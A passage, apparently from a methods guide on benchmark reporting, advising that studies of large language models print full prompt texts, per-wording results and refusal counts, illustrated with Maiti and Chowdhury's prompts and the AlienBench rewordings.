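- the scoring program, and the number of refusals and invalid responses for each wording
- the results for each wording, with and without the doubtful pairs

The full text of the prompts is the most important thing to report. Readers can spot the missing word "list" only because Maiti and Chowdhury printed all four of their prompts. It also helps to describe how the prompts differ. *AlienBench* (2026), which asks models to imagine a creature from another planet, explains how each of its five handwritten rewordings differs from the original and gives the scores for each. One rewording asks what the creature looks like and how it lives. A reader who thinks this asks for more than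 the original can exclude its scores and use those for the other four.
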